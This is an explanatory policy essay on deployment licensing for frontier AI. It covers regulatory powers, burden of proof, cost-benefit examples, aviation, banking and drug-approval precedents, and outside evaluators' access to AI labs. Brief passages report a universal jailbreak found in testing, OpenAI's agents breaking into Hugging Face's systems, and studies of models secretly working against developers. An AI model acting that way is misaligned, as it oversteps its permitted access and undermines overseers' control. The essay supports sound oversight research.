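# When a Regulator May Overrule a Developer's Decision to Deploy an AI Model

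## What a licence to deploy is, and who makes the decision

A licence to deploy an AI model is a government permission that a developer must hold before making the model available to users outside the company. Governments already require such permissions in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. They differ from other regulation mainly in timing. In considering licences for AI, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary enforcement penalises a firm after it has broken a rule, while a licensing authority decides whether to allow an activity before it begins.

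Such licences would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Lawmakers mostly identify them by the computing power used to train them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that lawmakers use this measure because developers can measure it and estimate it before training starts, although it is only a proxy for what a model can do. Several US measures set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵.

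### What the developer decides

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines deployment as a developer making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes giving the model to an outside body mainly for development or testing. It also excludes use by the developer's own staff, which the bill covers separately as internal use.

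The developer has to decide whether to release the model at all, when, to which users, through which channel and with which safeguards. It can change one of these decisions without changing the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) released under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in those fields, went only to vetted individuals and organisations.

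A draft statute by Dean W. Ball lists four channels for deploying a model: a hosted service, software that runs on the user's device, a release of the weights for download, and an open-source release that adds the code and training data. The channel matters because a developer can alter or withdraw a hosted model. Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that once a developer has uploaded a model in full, anyone can download or modify it.

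OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a large developer decides. The company first works out how a model might contribute to severe harm in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It then tests the model against tiers of capability. For instance, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the third if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole production cycle without human intervention.

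OpenAI assigns a model's tier through what it calls a holistic judgement on all the evidence, not from test scores alone. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI then applies safeguards, and the risk that remains is the residual risk. If it is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. Otherwise the company may deploy it, and records why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as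 Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of these procedures.

Competent people could disagree at several points in this process. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could help a person with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from very low to low, and went ahead with the release. An official who read the same evidence might have released the model too, or might have waited. The official's legal powers determine what they could do about Anthropic's decision.

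### A ladder of public powers

It is useful to distinguish five kinds of power. They differ in who bears the burden of proof and in what happens if the authority does not respond, whether it is satisfied or short of staff.

| Power | What the developer must do | Who bears the burden of proof | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publish or file information | The authority, if it alleges a missing or false filing; nobody has to prove safety | The release goes ahead |
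| Mandatory evaluation with advice | Hand over the model for testing | Nobody has to prove that the model is safe or unsafe | The release goes ahead, at the latest after a set period |
| Objection within a deadline | File evidence and wait | The authority, which needs a legal ground to object | The release goes ahead when the deadline passes |
| Stop order | Comply with the order | The authority, which must show that the legal ground exists | The model stays available |
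| Approval before release | Apply and wait | The developer, which must show that it meets the standard | The model stays unreleased |

A statute can combine several of these, and the details vary from bill to bill.

A duty of notice leaves the decision entirely with the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on each new frontier model before or when deploying it, covering its intended uses, any general restrictions and the results of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer could release the model without waiting for officials to reply. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day would apply to missing or knowingly misleading reports and, for large developers, to breaches of their own published safety framework. A developer that truthfully reported a worrying result could still release the model immediately if its framework allowed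 that.

Mandatory evaluation lets officials examine the model itself. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, proposes that CAISI, the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, test the most capable ones before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to disclose the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, a provision-by-provision commentary, identifies the lack of a power to block release as the plan's central issue.

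Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act has a similar structure. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill does not require government approval or the adoption of testers' suggested fixes, and it has no rule for tests that are still unfinished on day 21. Release does not depend on completing the tests, so the developer could presumably go ahead. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 is stricter in one respect. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would make deployment conditional on taking part in a federal testing programme, though not on passing the tests.

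A power to object within a deadline would let the authority act on what it found. For example, a developer might file its evidence and wait thirty days, during which the authority could forbid the release on a ground set out in the statute. If it did not object, the developer could proceed. Under Senator Warner's similar 21-day period, the NSA would have no power to object. With a deadline for objections, a slow authority could not hold up a product by inaction, but a dangerous model could be released because nobody got to the file in time.

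A stop order needs no waiting period, and an authority can issue one after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The order could cover only certain users, purposes or channels, or apply only while a specified safeguard was missing, so it could affect almost every part of the deployment decision. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order would also lapse unless the Secretary made a new finding, so inaction would favour the developer even after an intervention. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (October 2026) describes a draft bill from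 Anthropic that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Neither kind of order could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

When a model needs approval before release, the default is that it stays unreleased, and the developer bears the burden of showing that it should be allowed out. In Anderljung and colleagues' version, a developer obtains and keeps a deployment licence by demonstrating that it complies with specified safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a think-tank paper in favour of mandatory vetting, argues that clearance is worth something to the public only if the authority has actually judged the model safe on the evidence.

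Carpenter (2024) uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a licence depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, and doubts that a simple version would suit frontier AI, partly because the harms are deeply uncertain. Under such uncertainty, whether a model is deployed can depend on who bears the burden of proof. If the available tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, it will probably stay on the market when the authority must justify a stop order, but off the market when the developer must earn approval.

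### Licensing a developer, a model or an evaluator

A "licence" can be permission for a developer to operate or permission to deploy a particular model. If a government licenses the developer, officials judge whether the organisation is fit to do this work by examining its security, its procedures and perhaps its record. Bank licences in the EU are of this type, and supervisors can revoke them. A developer that lost such a licence could lose the right to offer any of its models. If the government licenses the model, officials examine one product, and a refusal does not affect the rest of the business.

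Smith separates three stages that a government could license: the computing hardware, the training and the deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a government could require a single licence at deployment and make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model.

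Licensing a model also requires defining it, and Carpenter lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product among the reasons for doubt. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, have identical weights, and it is unclear whether a licence for the version with stricter safeguards should cover the other. The FRONTIER Act handles a similar problem in its reporting rules by treating some changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, as substantial modifications that require a new report.

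The same bill would require a licence for evaluators of AI models but not for the models themselves, a distinction that is easy to miss. Large developers would have to register by filing a statement about their owners and contacts and paying a fee, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a registration because a model is unsafe. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside evaluator licensed by the government. To grant that licence, an official must find that the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but the model would stay available unless the Secretary issued an order or the developer withdrew it.

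### Two ways to review the same decision

An authority with full approval power can still use it in more than one way. In a hypothetical case, a statute allows an authority to refuse a licence only if a model's safeguards do not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A developer's tests show that its new model could help a novice produce a known pathogen. The developer adds filters, and hired attackers get past them a handful of times in several thousand attempts, obtaining only partial answers. The developer judges the remaining risk acceptable and plans to release the model to the public next week. The authority's staff read the same file and disagree. They would have offered the model to vetted laboratories for three months first.

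In a supervisory review, officials decide whether the developer's decision meets the legal standard. They check whether the developer ran the tests that the law requires, whether the results support its conclusion, and whether the remaining risk falls within the statutory limit. If all three are true, the developer gets its licence, even if officials would have preferred to wait. Otherwise, the authority refuses the licence and the developer chooses the remedy, such as better filters, fewer users or a later date.

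In a managerial review, officials decide what they would do if the model were theirs, and their decision replaces the developer's plan. For example, they might give vetted laboratories three months with the model.

The two terms are analytic labels with roots in utility and banking law, where courts have had to decide whether a regulator was supervising a company or running it. Supervisory review can be strict, and officials can repeat the tests, distrust the developer's account and refuse the licence. But they can refuse it only for a failure under the statute, not because they would prefer another plan.

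The weak point in the example is the word "acceptable". If the statute does not define it, officials have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The developer has just made that same judgement, so the two kinds of review become hard to distinguish. A fuller definition only partly solves the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act's standard for licensed evaluators, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who applies that standard has to estimate how much good the product will do, which a developer would normally regard as part of its own business.

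Any proposal to license deployment therefore raises the questions of when the authority may overrule the developer and whether it can limit its review to safety. The second question arises because a condition such as "vetted laboratories only, for three months" also determines who may buy the product and when the developer starts to earn money from it.

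## Why a regulator's judgement might replace the developer's, and why it might not

A developer and the public can want different things from a release even when they agree on every fact about the model. The developer counts its own gain and the share of any damage it would have to pay for, while the public has reason to count all the effects, including users' gains and the damage the developer would never pay for. Externalities, the effects that a decision-maker leaves out, are the main economic argument for letting an authority overrule the developer.

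### Harm that the developer would not pay for

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. Releasing it would bring society $8 billion in benefits, of which $3 billion would go to the developer. The expected harm is 2% of $500 billion, or $10 billion, so society's expected net loss is $2 billion. But the developer can lose no more in court than its $50 billion in assets. Its expected loss is 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is less than its $3 billion gain, so it deploys the model.

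In general, let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *H* the harm, *A* the developer's assets, *G* its private gain and *B* the total benefit. The developer deploys if *G* > *p* × min(*H*, *A*), while society gains only if *B* > *p* × *H*. With the other numbers fixed, the outcome depends on the probability:

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
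| 1% | +$2.5 billion | +$3 billion |
| 2% | +$2 billion | −$2 billion |
| 6% | 0 | −$22 billion |

Society breaks even at 1.6% and the developer at 6%. Between those figures, the developer would release a model that society should want it to hold back. The calculation also treats a small chance of ruin like a certain loss of the same average size. Anyone who thinks society should give up more than that average loss to avoid the chance of ruin would set the limit below 1.6%.

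The economist Steven Shavell made the underlying case for regulating in advance in his 1984 paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*. The threat of a lawsuit gives a firm too little reason to prevent harm it could not afford to pay for. Some firms also escape lawsuits altogether, for instance because victims cannot prove who harmed them.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters more for the largest AI companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes them as seeking trillion-dollar valuations, and a company worth that much could in principle pay $500 billion. In the example, it would face the full expected harm of $10 billion and hold the model back, unless it put the chance of a successful claim below 30%. It would then expect to pay less than $3 billion and would deploy the model. The disaster would probably also wipe out much of the company's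 market value before any claimant could collect.

This argument supports some kind of public intervention, but not necessarily a licence. A legislature could instead require insurance or make it easier to sue. But full liability can stop a release that would benefit society, because the developer captures only part of the benefit. At a 1% risk, the release in the example is worth a net $3 billion to society. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $5 billion to gain $3 billion, so it would cancel the release.

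So far the example has assumed that everyone sees the same evidence, which is often untrue. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a "universal jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. The newsletter's Shakeel Hashim concluded that no frontier developer should have the final say on its own releases, while accepting that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe. The episode is a good argument for letting an authority hold up a release until somebody independent has checked the safeguards, but a weaker one for letting officials decide how much risk is worth taking.

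### Why officials might decide worse

The example assumed a 2% risk, but nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. If the true risk is 1%, a regulator that blocks the release because it believes the risk is 2% costs society $3 billion. The developer can usually make a better estimate because it trained the model, has watched its own staff use it and knows where the safeguards are weak. Shavell counted such private knowledge as a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But a developer with $3 billion at stake has a motive to settle on a low estimate. A regulator may lack that motive, though it usually knows less about the model.

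Officials have interests too. The public will blame them if they approve a model and terrorists use it, but if they delay a model that would have sped up medical research, most of the patients who lost out will never know. Suppose an official counts all the expected harm but only a quarter of the benefit. At a 1% risk, that official would compare $2 billion of benefit with $5 billion of harm and refuse the release, even though its full benefit is $8 billion. Critics have long accused the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of this kind of caution. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how slowly it approved the rest.

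An authority also needs people who can understand the evidence, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. A staff shortage does the most damage when the authority has an approval power. The gap in pay and expertise also makes the authority easier for the industry to capture. Officials who depend on a company for information, and perhaps hope to work there, may come to share its view of what is reasonable.

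A government could also misuse the power to block deployment for political ends, by delaying the products of a developer that had criticised it and citing a doubt about safety. Because the science is so unsettled, there will nearly always be some real doubt to cite, and the developer would have trouble proving that it was a pretext. This is a reason to limit the grounds for refusal even if one trusts the officials' technical competence.

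### Discretion for supervisors, or a focus on the company

Some advocates of regulation accept most of these risks and still want officials to have wide discretion. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research institute GovAI, proposes a system modelled on bank supervision. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. They might begin with informal advice and spread good practice between companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

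Wills favours supervision mainly because legislators do not yet know which rules would work and detailed rules would soon be out of date, whereas supervisors can learn as they go and match their response to the problem. Wills also argues that companies will be more open with supervisors if openness earns them lighter treatment. Wills lists several objections, including regulatory capture, arbitrary decisions, a gradual widening of the supervisors' remit, and the risk that hackers will target the company secrets that supervisors hold. Wills thinks that careful design and good hiring can limit these problems.

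Wills's proposed "supervision" goes further than supervisory review, because Wills wants supervisors to bring the public interest into the deployment decision itself, which the company would otherwise make "according to its own wisdom". Unless a statute specified what would justify a delay, these supervisors could conduct managerial review whenever they liked.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than characteristics of its models. One reason they give is that computing thresholds miss dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly too small to meet the threshold in a 2024 California bill. They also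 point to risks that do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine two models that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes the drug more dangerous, so it makes sense to examine each product. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators examine the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring. They would have developers report regularly on new capabilities and precautions, with extra reports on major decisions. Nobody would then have to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one.

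If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right, an official who examines one model just before release may miss much of the danger. Yet their proposal does not settle who should decide whether to release a model. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, and mention possibilities from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. A company with excellent procedures may still want to release a model that officials consider too dangerous, and the law would need to cover that case. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that their approach could miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread beyond the largest companies.

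The two proposals are therefore largely compatible. Wills's supervisors would also spend most of their time on a company's practices, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's framework could include supervisors with strong powers. The proposals differ mainly in what would bring a developer under the law. Wills suggests covering developers that train a large model, while Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing coverage on how much a company spends. Older industries provide some evidence on the separate question of whether officials would use their discretion well.

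### Two failures of oversight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the Boeing 737 MAX before airlines could fly it. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

US law allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. By November 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS flight-control software to assess it independently. Boeing was partly responsible, and admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of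 its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

Delegation is only part of the explanation, because the FAA also had a chance to act on its own analysis. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion, so it did not misjudge the risk simply because others would bear the cost. A second opinion can be valuable even when a company bears most of the cost of its mistakes, provided it is independent.

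Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its supervisors had seen many of its problems. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When customers noticed, they withdrew about $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had criticised how the bank managed cash and risk, but had not made it fix the problems in time. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022, but the bank collapsed before they finished it.

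The supervisors had the legal power to intervene, since US bank supervisors can act against any "unsafe or unsound practice". But according to the Federal Reserve's review, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. This is awkward for Wills's proposal, which is modelled on bank supervision, because the discretion to begin gently and escalate also allows supervisors to keep waiting. A statute could reduce that problem by requiring supervisors to act, or to explain why they have not, when a serious finding remains unresolved past a fixed date.

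Both cases are famous because they ended badly, and they show little about how often officials make the opposite error of holding back a useful product. That error leaves no crash to investigate. To estimate its frequency, researchers have to compare outcomes under faster and slower regimes, and drug approval has provided the most data.

### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Until 1992 the FDA had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. Congress then allowed it to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target deadlines for its decisions. These were later six months for urgently needed drugs and ten months for most others. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They checked which ones later left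 the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

In the original study, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others. The FDA immediately objected, and Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. An FDA official also said that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller group in the study.

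Carpenter published a correction a few months later. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of 226 others, or only about 13 drugs and 11 drugs. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, said some were also missing from the FDA's records, and stood by the conclusion. With counts this small, a handful of errors can change the result considerably, and the correction cut the ratio between the two percentages from almost five to about three.

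The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues, which covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more problems later. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this happened because officials under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and risk management. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so both sides had a reputation to defend.

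The evidence that deadlines cause harm is suggestive but contested. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more problems. Even if the deadlines did cause harm, their benefits may have outweighed it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval under the fee programme had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had lost them no more than about 56,000.

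If an AI law gives officials a fixed number of days to review a model, they may stop asking questions when the time runs out. The law could partly remedy this by letting them extend the period once, for a stated reason, when a test has turned up something they do not yet understand.

### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

Much of the case against overruling developers rests on how little outsiders know. In late 2026 two developers began giving outsiders more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.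 Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withheld the architecture for fear of leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but said it would generally try to share such details when they really mattered.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that was reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

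These terms followed hard bargaining. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with a narrower task:

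- Apollo Research would have a team of six at the company for four months, to study whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce would spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended.
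- Goodfire would study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and would publish some of what it learned.

Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms from the announcements. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

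Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers said that the access assessors received fell well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, who pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company had not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but Transluce and OpenAI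 plan a second assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results influence release decisions.

Access to a developer's records would not be enough for a regulator to know as much as the developer. Three outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A public authority would have just as much material to review, probably with fewer specialists.

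Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, and admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and order changes. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate what the evaluators may see, and neither announcement gave an evaluator the power to delay a release. A regulator could still learn a good deal from METR's reports on Anthropic. But to rely on such reports when deciding whether to overrule a developer, it would need a legal right to the underlying evidence, including the parts the company removed before publication.

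## Supervising a firm and managing it: how the law has drawn the line

The distinction between supervising a company and managing it is at least a century old in US law. It began with disputes over what utilities could charge, in which a commission had to judge a company's spending without taking over its decisions.

### Telephone rates and the "power of management"

In 1919 the Missouri Public Service Commission ordered Southwestern Bell, a telephone company, to cut its rates. The commission estimated the company's costs to decide what rates were fair, but left out $174,048.60 that Southwestern Bell had paid its parent, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), for rented equipment, licences and services. That was 55% of a fee that AT&T set at 4.5% of the local company's revenue.

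Southwestern Bell won its case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Missouri ex rel. Southwestern Bell Telephone Company v. Public Service Commission* (1923). The majority found the new rates unconstitutionally low, mainly because the commission had ignored the steep rise in prices since before the war. It saw no sign of bad faith in the AT&T fee and thought the directors had used proper discretion on a matter of business judgement. The majority wrote that a state may enforce reasonable rates but does not own the company, and so lacks the "general power of management incident to ownership". The Court adopted a rule from an earlier Illinois case that a commission may not replace the directors' judgement with its own, or ignore an operating expense, unless the company's officers have abused their discretion.

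The rule did not fit the facts well. A board that buys from its own parent has an obvious reason to overpay, especially if customers will pay the bill. The Court noted that other local companies in the Bell system paid the same fee, but they were buying from the same parent. Deference to managers makes most sense when they bear the consequences of their mistakes. Southwestern Bell's directors might not have borne those consequences, and an AI developer might not bear them either.

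The Supreme Court abandoned its method of valuing utilities in 1944, but state courts kept the passage about management. In *So. Bell T. T. Co. v. Georgia Pub. Ser. Comm* (1948), the Georgia Supreme Court upheld an injunction against rates set by a commission that had struck out about $2.3 million of a telephone company's claimed annual costs. The rejected costs included another AT&T fee, $556,000 of operators' wages and $97,180 in losses on staff lunch rooms. Later decisions that cite the case repeat the principle in stronger language. An Alabama court warned in 1978 against "usurping managerial prerogatives", the decisions that belong to a company's managers, and a West Virginia court wrote in 1980 that a commission is not a "super board of directors". But the West Virginia court also said a commission may disapprove dishonest or clearly inefficient conduct. A commission has to form a view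 of how an efficient company would have behaved before it can decide what is clearly inefficient.

### Prudence review

In prudence review, a commission judges after the fact whether management spent money sensibly. The idea appears in Justice Louis Brandeis's separate opinion in the Southwestern Bell case. Brandeis agreed that the Missouri rates were too low, but wanted to base rates on the money a utility had prudently invested. In one footnote he wrote that a commission should presume an investment was reasonable unless someone shows otherwise, and should exclude only dishonest or obviously wasteful or imprudent spending. In another he equated prudent investment with what a company normally should have paid, rather than what it did pay.

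These footnotes can lead to quite different reviews. Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion on a power station, and the commission's engineers think a well-run company would have spent $900 million. If the commission asks only whether the spending was obviously wasteful, it may well accept the whole sum. If it asks what the station should have cost, customers will pay for $900 million and shareholders will lose the other $300 million.

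The rule against managing has eroded mainly through prudence review. In the 1980s US commissions used it to make shareholders absorb billions of dollars of spending on nuclear plants. In the example, the commission never orders the utility to build a different power station, but a board that has just lost $300 million will want to know what the commission would do before building another. Commissions usually try to limit this effect by judging a decision on what managers knew when they made it, though a cost overrun is hard to ignore once it has happened.

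A legislature could have the same influence over AI deployment without requiring a licence. If a developer faced large fines whenever an official later judged a release unwise, it would probably ask the official before releasing a model and treat the answer as an instruction.

### Banks and "unsafe or unsound" practices

Since 1966 US bank regulators have been able to order an institution to stop any "unsafe or unsound practice", which the statute does not define. *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan Association v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981), decided by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a Louisiana savings institution that divided its annual interest rate by 360 to get a daily rate, then charged that rate for 365 days. Borrowers with an 8% loan therefore paid about 8.11%. The method was legal, but for more than three years Gulf Federal promised a 365-day calculation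 in its contracts, while also stating an exact monthly payment based on the 360-day method. Only one of more than 400 borrowers noticed the discrepancy.

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board ordered Gulf Federal to refund the difference. It argued that breaking contracts was unsound because borrowers could claim their money back and the public could lose confidence in the institution. But the court held that a practice is unsound only if it has a "reasonably direct effect" on an institution's financial soundness. In 1966 the bill's House sponsor had assured worried colleagues that the new powers related strictly to the government's risk as insurer of deposits. The refunds that borrowers might claim were a small and remote danger to Gulf Federal's finances, and the Board's order would have made the loss certain. The court wrote that letting officials also act whenever the public might think a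 contract unfair would lead to "open-ended supervision".

This limits the reasons for intervening, but it does not settle whose judgement prevails when the reason is proper, which was the issue in Southwestern Bell. An official who cared only about soundness could still try to run a bank, for instance by choosing its bonds. The court's definition of an unsafe or unsound practice, taken from John Horne, the Board's chairman in 1966, offers some protection against that. The practice must be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" and one that could lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage, so an official has to point to a standard that others accept.

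Other courts have applied the phrase differently. Some use Horne's definition without adding to it, while others require an "abnormal" or "undue" risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also derived its long-held reading from Horne's definition, and it reaffirmed that reading in an enforcement decision (OCC, 2014).

In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, proposed their own definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice". The agencies said in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025) that the lack of a statutory definition had led to enforcement actions and criticisms unrelated to material financial risk. They adopted a final rule on 27 August 2026. The rule takes effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize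 uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) notes that no regulation had defined the phrase before. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

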